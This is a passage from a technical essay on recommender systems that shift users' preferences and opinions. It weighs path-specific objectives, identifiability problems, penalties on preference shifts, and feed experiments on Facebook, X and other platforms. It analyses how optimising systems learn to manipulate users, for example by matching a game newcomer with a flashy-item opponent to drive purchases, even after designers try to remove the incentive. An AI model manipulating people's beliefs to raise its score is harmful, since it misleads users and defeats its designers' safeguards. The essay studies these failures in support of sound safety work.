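In the experiment, context-swapping reduced the drift in users' tastes at first but later increased it. Constantly moving the networks between populations slowed their learning, so their early recommendations were less accurate and changed users' tastes less. But training on many populations also stopped the networks from relying on the quirks of any one. They became more accurate, showed users their favourite topics more reliably, and eventually caused more drift. Anyone who ended the evaluation early would have concluded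 that the method worked.

### Influence through a correlated variable

Another objection applies even in a stable environment. Farquhar and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman (2021) with observing that a system may systematically influence a variable without any incentive to do so, if that variable shares information with the score. Armstrong and Gorman were criticizing the content selector that Carey and colleagues designed, which predicts clicks as if the user still had their original opinions.

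One example is a mobile game with a system that chooses each new player's first opponent and is scored on how much the player then spends. A known trick is to match a newcomer with a stronger player who carries an expensive item. The newcomer loses, blames the item and buys one. To stop this, the designers have the system predict purchases as if the match had not changed how the player ranks the items.

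In the first version, the system can choose an opponent with a plain longsword that costs 5 or one with a flashy sword that costs 20 but works no better. Either match teaches the newcomer that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy sword also convinces them that it is the better weapon. An ordinary spending maximiser picks that opponent and earns 20. With the ranking held fixed, the newcomer would see the swords as equally good and buy the cheaper one, so both matches score 5 and the system has no reason either to mislead the newcomer or to avoid doing so.

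In the second version, a flashy *mace* replaces the flashy sword. It is again no better than the longsword, but players use it differently, and watching a skilled opponent teaches the newcomer how. The match now changes the player's knowledge along with their ranking:

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | sword | equal | 5 |
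| Mace | mace | mace is better | 20 |
| Mace, with ranking held fixed | mace | equal | never observed |

The objective depends on the last row, but no match produces it, so the system has to predict it from the other two rows. Two theories would fit every match perfectly. If the system learned that players buy whichever weapon they rank higher, it would predict 5 for the last row, and the remedy would work. If it learned that players buy whichever weapon they know how to use, it would predict 20 and go on matching newcomers with mace-wielders as if the designers had changed nothing.

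More data may not solve the problem. With enough players, a few will lose to a mace and still rank the weapons equally, but they may be unusual. One might be an artist who ignores how weapons perform and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on this artist's buying habits.

The designers of the content selector accepted part of the criticism. They agreed that a system can still influence a variable without a control incentive, especially when the variable and the score are statistically dependent. They had already renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. The critics responded that "side effect" understates the danger, because the system can learn to act just as it would if it were trying to change the ranking.

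In the second version of the game, if the system attributes the extra spending to knowledge, it chooses the same opponents as an ordinary spending maximiser, and the players end up equally misled. The causal diagram is still correct and has no path from the ranking to the score, but the ranking's effect has entered the score through the system's mistaken estimate of how knowledge affects spending.

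In another reply in the same discussion, a commenter blamed the example's diagram. The arrow from match to spending stands for every route that the designers have not drawn separately, including knowledge. If designers object to influence through knowledge, they can add it to the diagram and hold it fixed too. They can do the same for any other route they find, but each time the system becomes less able to earn money, and eventually it would be simpler to pick opponents at random. The commenter preferred to say that such methods *suppress* an incentive rather than remove it.

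Holding knowledge fixed answers the objection in the mace example, but it also means the system is not rewarded for teaching a player something true about the game, such as how to use a mace. The designers would have to decide that the system should not use the player's knowledge to raise its score, just as it should not use the ranking.

### Systems that act as if they had the incentive

The first premise has its own weakness, because whether a system has an incentive can depend on how an analyst diagrams it. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe an *actor-critic* system, in which one learning part, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's prediction is the actor's score. In a diagram of the actor alone, its action changes the state of the world, but no path leads from that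 state to the score. The actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive over the state, by the definition for a single decision. It still behaves as if it were controlling the state to get more reward, because the critic has learned which actions lead to high-reward states.

Carey makes the same point about Q-learning, the algorithm behind the polarisation experiment. The learner has an incentive over the future state if the analyst treats all of it as one agent that maximises reward, but the future state is a side effect if the agent is only the part that looks up the highest number in the learner's table. The program is identical either way, and any harm it does is just as finely tuned to its reward.

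### Whether real opinions are stable

The most direct evidence about stability comes from experiments that alter people's feeds. The largest took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen users. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part for three months. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Neither their views on political issues nor their feelings about the two parties became significantly more or less polarised.

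In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) made a more selective change to what people saw. They cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a random subset of the 23,377 users in the study. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and could rule out average effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations.

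These results suggest that political attitudes are stable, but they don't rule out slow change. The second experiment could not rule out an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations every three months, which would add up to a full standard deviation in five years if none of it faded. The experiments also changed participants' feeds but left most of their friends on the usual one, so they could have missed effects that spread between people.

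Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount.

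The researchers chose those posts expecting them to affect people's feelings, so the result is most directly relevant to whether feelings are manipulable. It is also relevant to whether they are stable, because a recommender could produce the same feed for other reasons. If hostile posts get more clicks, a path-specific system will rank them higher just to get the clicks, and the reader's feelings will change in the same way.

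*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's ordinary algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. For example, they became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise the issues that Republicans consider important. Their party allegiance and feelings about the other party did not change significantly. So even within politics, some parts of the user state appear more stable than others.

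The null results give limited support to path-specific objectives, because these objectives are worth using only for a state that is both manipulable and stable. If replacing an engagement-driven feed with a chronological one doesn't change an attitude, then the engagement-driven feed was not manipulating that attitude much, and removing the incentive would have changed little. A more capable system might find new ways to change the attitude, but experiments on existing feeds can't show that the attitude would be stable against that system's side effects.

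In the X experiment, turning the algorithm on changed users' opinions, but turning it off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was turned off. A designer could reasonably class the list of followed accounts as robust state, like loyalty to the platform. A path-specific system could then lengthen the list whenever that brought in clicks, and its score would exclude those accounts' later effects on the user's opinions.

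## Whether the objective can be determined from data

Experiments like those on Facebook and X compare groups of users who saw different feeds. A path-specific objective needs a comparison, for each user, between seeing only the post the system is considering and seeing only the default post. No user can be observed in both situations, so designers have to infer the comparison from data about different people.

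A quantity is *identifiable* from experiments if the results of every possible experiment would fix its value. If two models predict the same result for every experiment but give the quantity different values, no amount of data can show which value is right. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows which path-specific effects are identifiable from experiments.

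### When a variable lies on both kinds of path

One example is AZT, an AIDS drug with harsh side effects. In the model, AZT can cause headaches, which patients treat with painkillers, and pneumonia, which they treat with antibiotics. Everything in the model except headaches affects survival directly. Experiments can show how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. They can't show the same for antibiotics, because pneumonia affects survival both directly, which is part of the effect being measured, and through antibiotics, which isn't.

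The general theorem is that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if and only if some variable *W* has all of the following:

- a counted path from the action to *W*
- a counted path from *W* to the score
- an uncounted path from *W* to the score.

Avin and colleagues use the term *recanting witness* for a variable that must behave as if the system had taken the action on one path and as if it had taken the default on another. They prove that an effect is identifiable when there is no recanting witness, assuming that no hidden factor influences two of the variables at once.

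Farquhar and colleagues restate this theorem with the condition reversed, writing that an effect is not identifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable. They then give the robust state after one step as an example of such a variable and conclude that their objective is not identifiable. That conclusion follows from the original theorem and contradicts their restatement, so the "no" appears to be a slip that doesn't affect their conclusion.

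Robust state is a witness because it affects later rewards both directly and through the user's opinions. In a recommender, whether someone reads an article can be a witness, because reading it counts as engagement and also changes the reader's mind. The system's later posts are witnesses too, since it chooses them in response to earlier clicks and they both earn clicks and shift opinions. One-step effects are an exception because none of this has time to happen in a single step.

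### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

The problem appears in a small example where a system can show an article in its default version or a new one. Showing the new version counts as "acting". The robust state *W* is whether the user reads to the end. The delicate state *Z* is whether the user comes away with strong opinions, which happens exactly when they read to the end, so *Z* copies *W*. The system then shows a follow-up post suited to strong opinions if the user finished the article, and to mild opinions if not. It scores 1 if the post suits the user's opinions (*W* = *Z*) and 0 otherwise.

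A fair coin *E*, representing the user's mood that day, determines whether the user reads. In the first model, *W* = *E*, so the version makes no difference to any user. In the second, users read the new version if and only if they would have skipped the default.

In both models, half of users read the article whichever version they see, readers form strong opinions, and the follow-up always suits them. If experimenters could set people's opinions directly, the follow-up would suit half of users in both models. Every other experiment also gives matching results.

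The path-specific score of acting takes the same user's *W* from the new version and *Z* from the default version. The two values always match in model one and never match in model two.

| | Not acting | Acting, model one | Acting, model two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score with an independently drawn baseline | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The difference can change what the system does. If acting also earned a bonus of 0.1, the path-specific objective would favour acting in model one, by 1.1 to 1, and not acting in model two, by 1 to 0.1. Even with unlimited experimental data, designers would not know which system to build.

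Trying both versions on the same user would help only if the user's mood and opinions stayed the same between trials, and the worry is that the first version changes them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) studies systems in which experimenters can feed different versions of an input to different mechanisms for the same individual. A platform could do something like this by showing a user one post while its ranking software receives a record of another. But even these experiments cannot realise a counterfactual that requires one mechanism to run in two conflicting ways, and here the same user would have to both read the article and skip it.

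Avin and colleagues prove their theorem with a similar pair of models, in which the action also changes how common the witness is. The two models give the same results in every experiment, but the path-specific probability of the outcome is 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

A witness doesn't always prevent designers from determining the objective from data. In the two-day toy case, suppose only people who click on the polarising post form strong opinions. The first-day click is then a witness, but the score is just the sum of two days' clicks. Designers can measure the first day's clicks by showing the polarising post, and the second day's by showing other users the ordinary post. The total is still 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The article example is harder because its score depends on how *W* and *Z* combine in each person.

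### Drawing the baseline independently

Designers can avoid the problem by replacing the same user's counterfactual opinions with an opinion drawn at random, independently of what happens in the real run. They draw it from an estimate of how common each opinion would be under the default. In the article example, this gives a score of one half in both models, and experiments can determine that score. The state and policy baselines work the same way when designers sample from an estimated distribution. A fixed-state baseline needs no counterfactual, since it uses the opinions the user has now.

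This substitute, an independent draw, still removes the incentive to change opinions because the drawn opinion doesn't depend on the action. But it can favour different actions from the path-specific objective. With the bonus of 0.1, acting scores 0.6 and not acting scores 0.5 under the independent draw in both models, even though the path-specific objective strongly favours not acting in one of them.

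Statisticians have studied the same substitution in medicine. A recent method replaces the witness on one of its paths with an independent draw from the same distribution, called a *recanting twin*. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) simulated how often the resulting effects differ from the originals in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*. They used 320 settings across four scenarios, chosen so that effects were nonlinear and differed in direction between people. The recanting-twin effects had the opposite sign to the originals in 5% to 43% of cases, and ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56%. For a recommender, the sign of the total path-specific effect decides whether an action beats the default, so a sign error would change what the system shows.

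The disagreement depended heavily on how strongly the witness's value under one treatment correlates with its value under the other in the same person. That correlation distinguishes model one from model two, and nobody can observe it. Le and colleagues also show when the substitution is harmless. The two kinds of effect are equal if the outcome is linear and the witness and the later variable don't interact, and they have the same sign if each path affects everyone in the same direction.

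### Simulators and what they build in

In a simulation, designers can rerun the same random events with a different action, so they can compute the path-specific score. They can also read the program to see whether it implements model one or model two.

A simulation can determine the objective because its programmer chose the rules for how users respond. Suppose the simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each user, and the user reads the default version of the article if the number is below 0.5. If the programmer applies the same rule to the new version, the simulator is model one, in which the same users read either version. If the rule for the new version is "above 0.5", it is model two, in which the users who would read the new version are those who would not read the default. Both models fit real data equally well. Most programmers would write the first without thinking of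 it as a claim about people. Reusing the same random numbers in both runs doesn't help, because the rule still determines which numbers lead a user to read the article.

The same difficulty arises for robots. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes how two models can predict the same visible movements but attribute them to different hidden friction or contact. The models then make different predictions about what another action would have done in that episode. For people, the hidden factors include mood, attention and whatever else happened that day.

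*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives a medical version with continuous outcomes. Alice takes a dose of 4 and has a health score of 5, which is below average for that dose. In one model, patients who do badly on one dose do equally badly on the other, and Alice would have scored about 6.9 on a dose of 6. In another, patients who do badly on the lower dose do well on the higher one, and she would have scored about 12.6. Both models predict the same trial results. De Lara calls the choice between such models arbitrary and unfalsifiable, which seems right if the only evidence is trial data. Knowledge of how the drug works might still make one model far more plausible, but there is little comparable knowledge about opinions.

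### Independence across worlds

Another approach is to assume the missing relationship. *Cross-world independence* means that, given the recorded facts about a person, what they would do in one hypothetical situation is unrelated to what they would do in an incompatible one. For a single step, this means that among users with the same recorded facts, whether the default post would have given a user strong opinions is unrelated to how that user would respond to the new post if they held any given opinion. An unrecorded trait, such as being easily provoked, could make this assumption false.

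*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure this assumption. It might fail even if researchers randomised both the post and the opinion. So even the exception for one-step effects depends on an assumption that experiments can't check. In the structural causal models behind causal influence diagrams, the assumption follows from making the background variables independent of one another. Researchers have long disputed whether to accept it. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, distinguish four classes of graphical model partly by how much independence of this kind they assume.

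The usual form of the assumption is also not enough over several steps. In *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments*, Ou, He and Nabi (2026) come closest to the statistics a recommender would need. They estimate path-specific effects when people are treated repeatedly and other variables change between treatments, and apply the method to smoking, body mass index and blood pressure in the Framingham Heart Study. Their sensitivity analysis shows how the estimates change as cross-world independence fails by different amounts, but their method still requires that there be no recanting witness.

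With a witness, designers would have to assume how the values of the *same* variable in the two worlds are related. If they assume independence here too, they get the independent draw. Under that assumption, someone who would have read one version of an article is no more likely than anyone else to have read the other. This is hard to believe, since some people read nearly everything and others read almost nothing. A linear model goes to the opposite extreme and identifies the effect by assuming that the action shifts the witness by the same amount for everyone with the same recorded characteristics.

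Some statisticians prefer to avoid cross-world quantities. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) instead considers the effects of changes that a future trial could make. A platform might pair a polarising headline with a neutral article to separate what attracts clicks from what changes minds. The results match the nested counterfactuals under standard assumptions, except when there is a recanting witness. Even then, the trial might be worth running, because a designer may care more about what a neutral article would do than about the counterfactual.

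### Bounds

Designers who don't want to commit to one model can compute the range of values across all compatible models. In the article example, the path-specific score of acting lies between 0 and 1, and models one and two reach the two ends, so the range doesn't exclude any possible score.

In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) studied what would have happened on a recorded path of decisions if the system had acted differently. This requires comparing the same individual under two actions when the data show only one. They found formulas for the range of possible counterfactual probabilities, which avoid a search that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Without further assumptions, these ranges are often too wide to be useful, and the uncertainty compounds over many steps. In one toy problem, a transition with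 an ordinary probability of 0.4 had a counterfactual probability of anywhere from 0 to 1.

They therefore add two assumptions, which narrow that range to exactly 0.4. *Counterfactual stability* means that a different action leads to a different result only if it makes that result relatively more likely. *Counterfactual monotonicity* means that observing a result can't make that result less likely in the counterfactual world, or make another result that was possible but didn't happen more likely there.

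Assuming stability would settle the article example in favor of model one, because reading is equally common under both versions and so each user must do the same under both. Stability in effect assumes that if a new version doesn't change *how many* people read, it doesn't change *who* reads. That seems reasonable for a new font, but much less so for a divisive headline, which could attract one half of the audience and put off the other.

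More data can narrow the bounds only so far. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extended the method to transition probabilities estimated from records. In a small grid world, the average value of the policy they were testing was 333:

| Source of the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
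|---|---|---|
| 10,000 recorded paths | 183 | 398 |
| 1,000,000 recorded paths | 241 | 389 |
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 |

The gap in the last row remains even when the probabilities are known exactly and both assumptions hold. Picking one convenient model instead can produce a policy that performs poorly under another compatible model. The researchers compared their policies with ones based on the Gumbel-max model, a popular assumption about how randomness carries over between actions, and evaluated both under the worst compatible model. In Frozen Lake, a small navigation task, their policies averaged 34.6 and the Gumbel-max policies averaged −4.8.

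A cautious designer might likewise score every action by its lower bound. For a path-specific objective, this favours the default action, because its two runs are the same run and its score is therefore known exactly, while uncertainty lowers the score of every other action. In the article example with the bonus, acting scores 0.1 in the worst case and not acting scores 1, so the system would never act. If the default is a random recommender, this training would push the system toward recommending at random.

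### The graph, the user's state and the computing cost

All of these methods start from a graph, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that drawing one is difficult when it is unclear how to divide the world into variables. A mistake in the graph can hide the identification problem as well as an incentive. For example, if designers leave out the arrow from reading to opinions, the graph no longer shows the witness, even though reading still affects people's opinions.

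What designers class as delicate also determines what can be learned from data. They could class reading as delicate, along with opinions, and hold both at their baseline. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) mentions a similar option in medicine, treating the witness and the later variable as joint mediators. Every blocked path then starts at the action, and there is no witness. But the system then gets no credit for an article that more people want to read. If designers do this for everything that affects opinions, the score may include little beyond the immediate response.

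The objective also needs data on the user state. If part of that state is hidden from the system but known to its designers, they can still compute the score. In a simulation the designers know the whole state, but on a real platform neither they nor the system can observe users' opinions and moods. Surveys reach few users, and only occasionally, and users with different interests can produce identical click records, as the example of Alice and Bob showed.

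Farquhar and colleagues reported extra training time of under 15% for their recommender simulation, but this is a poor guide to the work a real system would require. Their program could look up users' preferences and replace them with baseline values. A real system would have to measure people's opinions, learn how posts change them, and simulate a default policy for millions of users at every decision.

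## Learning how preferences move and penalising unusual shifts

A platform can't observe how its users' preferences would have changed under a different recommender, but it can try to estimate this from records of what they saw and chose. Carroll and colleagues made the fullest early attempt in their 2022 work on preference shifts. They trained a model of how preferences change, used it to predict how an untried recommender would affect users, and penalised recommenders that moved preferences in unusual ways.

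Some recommenders already tracked changing tastes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* describes a 2009 version of matrix factorisation that fits a linear model of how preferences change, as well as neural networks that track a user's interests within a single session. These methods improve recommendations, but they don't show how much of the change the recommendations caused.

### Inferring preferences from choices

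At each step, the recommender shows a list of items $s_t$, called a slate, and the user picks one item $x_t$. The user's preferences $u_t$ are part of an internal state $z_t$, which also includes everything else that affects later behaviour, such as what the user expects to see next. The next internal state depends on the current one and the slate. The platform records only slates and choices, so this is a hidden Markov model, in which an observer has to infer a changing state from the signals it produces.

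Getting from choices to preferences requires a rule for how people choose. Carroll and colleagues assume

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^T u_t}$$

where $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of the slate that item *x* takes up. Users tend to pick items that are common on the slate and match their preferences, and β again measures how consistently they follow those preferences.

The training data do not include users' preferences. A neural network takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule uses this distribution to calculate the probability that the user will choose each item in the next slate. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the items users actually chose.

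To predict the effects of a recommender that nobody has deployed, the researchers run the network forward:

1. Give the network a user's recorded history and obtain a distribution over the next preferences.
2. Let the new recommender choose a slate.
3. Use the choice rule to draw an item that the user might pick.
4. Add the slate and the item to the history as though they were real, and repeat.

The average over many runs is a forecast of the user's preferences under the new recommender.

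This forecast starts from a user whom the platform has already influenced. To estimate how the user's preferences would have developed under a different recommender from the beginning, Carroll and colleagues use one network to infer the user's initial preferences from later choices, and another to predict how those preferences would have changed. These counterfactual estimates were less accurate than the forecasts, partly because the first network recovers only the initial preferences, not the rest of the user's internal state. The estimates also describe users with similar histories rather than this user.

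### Safe shifts and the penalised objective

Designers may not know which changes in preferences are good, so Carroll and colleagues choose some changes that they trust, called *safe shifts*, and treat large departures from them as suspect. They use two safe shifts. The cruder one keeps the user's preferences at their initial values $u_0$, which makes any change suspect. The other is the natural preference shift, which they approximate by the preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ the user would have under a random recommender.

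They measure how far a policy π has moved the user from a safe course by

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^T u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^T u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

*D* measures how much more the user now values the items they picked under π than the reference user would have. If a system has converted someone to conspiracy theories, they value conspiracy content more than their former self would, so *D* is large. *D* is negative when the reference user would have valued the items more, so it isn't a distance in the geometric sense.

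The objective is engagement minus $\nu_1$ times the distance from initial preferences and $\nu_2$ times the distance from natural ones. Write $\hat r_t(u) = (x_t^{\pi})^T u$ for the value of the chosen item to a user with preferences *u*. Collecting terms gives

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi}) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\big]$$

In the experiments all three terms had equal weight, which corresponds to setting both penalties to one third.

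The first term still rewards engagement from the changed user, so the penalty weakens the incentive to change people but doesn't remove it. We can calculate how much it weakens the incentive in the two-day toy case if we count clicks as engagement. A random recommender shows the polarising post to half of users, so its reference user is expected to click 0.65 times on the second day.

| First-day post | Clicks from the actual user | With initial opinions | With opinions under a random recommender | Sum |
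|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 3.15 |
| Polarising | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 3.15 |

The polarising post gains 0.2 in the first column and loses 0.1 in each of the next two, so the posts tie. If strong opinions raised second-day clicks to 0.9 instead of 0.8, the polarising post would score 3.3 and the other 3.2. Under a path-specific objective, the polarising post would still score 0.1 lower, however valuable polarised users became.

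Raising the penalties until they add up to one would eliminate the first term but leave the flaw from the Charlie example. The actual user still picks the items, so the system can gain by changing what they pick. This would usually give it a reason to keep the user close to the reference preferences, and Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static.

### The simulation

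Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because only in a simulation could they check whether the estimated preferences were right. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two point the same way. Users' preferences start at around 130°. Their choices are most consistent when their preferences are near 80° or 270°, and a system gains most near 270°.

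The users' preferences change by a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to prefer. At each step, users lean toward preferences they expect future slates to satisfy, and they expect those slates to resemble the most common items on the current slate. The learning method had no access to this rule. It had 10,000 recorded trajectories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for checking.

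With a random recommender, users drifted mostly toward 80°. A reinforcement learner with no penalty pushed them the other way and concentrated them in one region, and a myopic recommender did the same but less strongly. The scores below are calculated from the users' true preferences and averaged over 1,000 trajectories. The reported sums differ slightly from the totals of the rounded columns.

| Recommender | Trained on | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
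|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, unpenalised | simulated users | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalised | simulated users | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, unpenalised | simulated users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | simulated users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-horizon, unpenalised | learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

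The unpenalised long-horizon system got the most engagement by supplying items that its users' earlier selves would on balance have disliked. With the penalty, the system supplied items those earlier selves would on balance have liked, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, which seems to understate the loss. Among the systems trained on the learned model, the penalty reduced engagement by 14%, although the unpenalised system had already lost engagement because of the model's errors.

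The penalty *raised* engagement for the myopic recommender. A myopic system doesn't plan ahead, so its later results depend partly on luck, and the researchers describe the penalised version's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

The last row is the most relevant to a real platform, which couldn't safely train an experimental recommender on its users and would have to train it on a learned model of them instead. In that row, the penalised system did almost as well as the one trained directly on the simulated users.

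The learned model was less reliable for evaluating the systems. For the unpenalised system trained on simulated users, it estimated a sum of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, and a value under natural preferences of 2.05 when the true value was −1.09. For the unpenalised system trained on the learned model itself, it estimated a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It therefore greatly overestimated the systems that shifted preferences most, which are the ones it is meant to detect. It still rated both penalised systems much higher than the unpenalised ones, but it reversed the order of the two penalised systems, ranking the one trained on it higher.

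### What the results depend on

The summed measure can't show that the penalised system is better for users, because it adds up the three terms that system was trained to maximise, while the unpenalised system was trained on only one of them. The rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the optimisation worked. Whether users are better off depends on whether initial and natural preferences are good standards, and the examples of Bob and Derek showed that scoring by either can go wrong.

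The method's reliance on an assumed choice rule is a more technical weakness. Suppose a user once picked the better of two items 73% of the time and now does so 98% of the time. The user may care about the difference four times as much as before, or may care the same amount and choose more consistently. Both explanations predict the same clicks, so the network's estimate depends on the β that the designers assumed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several distributions over preferences can produce the same choices, but argue that inferring preferences and their dynamics without such an assumption seems too difficult.

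They also tested the network with a moderately wrong choice rule. Its estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, and its predictions of choices got worse as the rule became more wrong. A platform can compare predicted choices with real ones, so designers could treat poor predictions as a warning that the rule is wrong. But this works only for errors that affect predicted choices, and the two explanations of the 98% imply the same choices.

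Two features of the simulation made the task easier. Users had to pick something from every slate, so they couldn't ignore the feed or leave. And about 40% of the slates in the training data were exactly what the random recommender would have shown, which gave the network a lot of evidence about the "natural" course. Few real platforms show random feeds that often, so the natural course would be much further from anything in their logs.

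Even a perfect estimate of $u_t$ would leave out much of what people mean by preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe $u_t$ as a hidden variable behind behaviour in the moment. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, which can point in different directions. A recommender could leave someone's wants unchanged while weakening a longer commitment, or the reverse. Asking people directly is also a problem, because research cited by Kanwal and Tran shows that the way someone asks about preferences helps to form the answer.

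### What a random feed does to real users

Carroll and colleagues' ideal of natural change is how preferences would shift if a user could see all available content and choose freely from it. No one can observe this, so they use a random recommender as a proxy. A random slate at least takes away the recommender's control over what the user sees. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* calls the reasoning behind this approach promising but its execution lacking, and objects that some users welcome changes caused by a recommender.

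A random feed also changes people's preferences. According to *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. In research on advertising and audiovisual content, each additional exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. If recommendations work the same way, a random feed pulls everyone's tastes toward whatever the platform has most of.

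*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, in which 2 million users saw random posts instead of their personalised feed, while 6 million others kept theirs. Over a month, the users given random posts spent 35% less time on the platform. They saw 27% fewer posts attacking minorities on average, but those who had previously seen very few of these posts saw about 13 instead of 10. Users with the strongest interest in such posts sought them out or spent more time on other apps.

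For those users, the "natural" course would partly reflect the influence of other companies' recommenders. For the users who saw more hateful posts than before, the random feed is a doubtful standard of safety. But a survey of more than 8,000 participants found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and its results ruled out changes as small as 5 percentage points. The choice between a random and a personalised reference may therefore make little difference to attitudes like these over a month.

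### Later work with real data

Since 2022, researchers have applied parts of the method to real data, but mostly to records of behaviour. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) learns changing preferences from data on books and can track, for example, a reader's collapsing interest in children's books. It checks the learned preferences against the categories of books users interacted with, which also depend on what the system showed them. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines whether Amazon's book recommender has made it harder over time for readers to change their preferences. It has to use public ratings, a biased fraction of the data the recommender receives.

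*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) obtains a real counterfactual for YouTube's side of the interaction. Several automated accounts first watch the same sequence of videos, so that YouTube has the same record of each. One account then keeps following a real user's choices, while the others pick recommendations by fixed rules. Comparing the accounts separates the influence of the user's choices on what gets watched from that of the algorithm. Because bots have no opinions to change, the method can't measure how the videos affect a viewer.

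Other researchers still assume the rule for how preferences change. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) look for recommendation policies that balance clicks against harmful consumption once users' interests have settled. Their policies did better than the alternatives on both measures in a film-recommendation setting that started from real data but simulated users' later changes.

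Direct measurements of changing preferences are rare. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected 83,024 ratings from 160 people over 13 weeks. Before a planned life event, participants rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of events, between two and five of the six had moved by at least three points on a 7-point scale. Preferences can therefore shift a good deal within weeks for reasons unrelated to any recommender, and a learned model would have to separate these shifts from the ones a recommender causes.

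### Language models as simulated users

Designers can also fill in the counterfactual with a language model, by giving it a person's history, showing it a different feed and asking what the person would do. This works fairly well for current tastes. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users were shown equal numbers of films that their real counterparts had and hadn't rated, and could tell which were which with 82% accuracy. Recommender settings tuned on these simulated users also increased engagement among real ones.

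Predicting the *effect* of showing someone different content is harder. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a finding that unadjusted language-model outputs recover only 39% of the real effect in a set of headline experiments. Predicting long-term effects adds more error. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that a simulated click must stand in for a real click, which must then stand in for the long-term outcome.

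When tested against long records of real behaviour, simulators also make people too agreeable and too similar. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used three months of logs from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Simulated users responded positively far more often than real ones and differed much less from one another. The best language model scored 44.55 at predicting what users did, compared with 56.11 for human annotators given the same information. If a feed would radicalise only a few unusual users, a simulator that makes everyone average will miss them.

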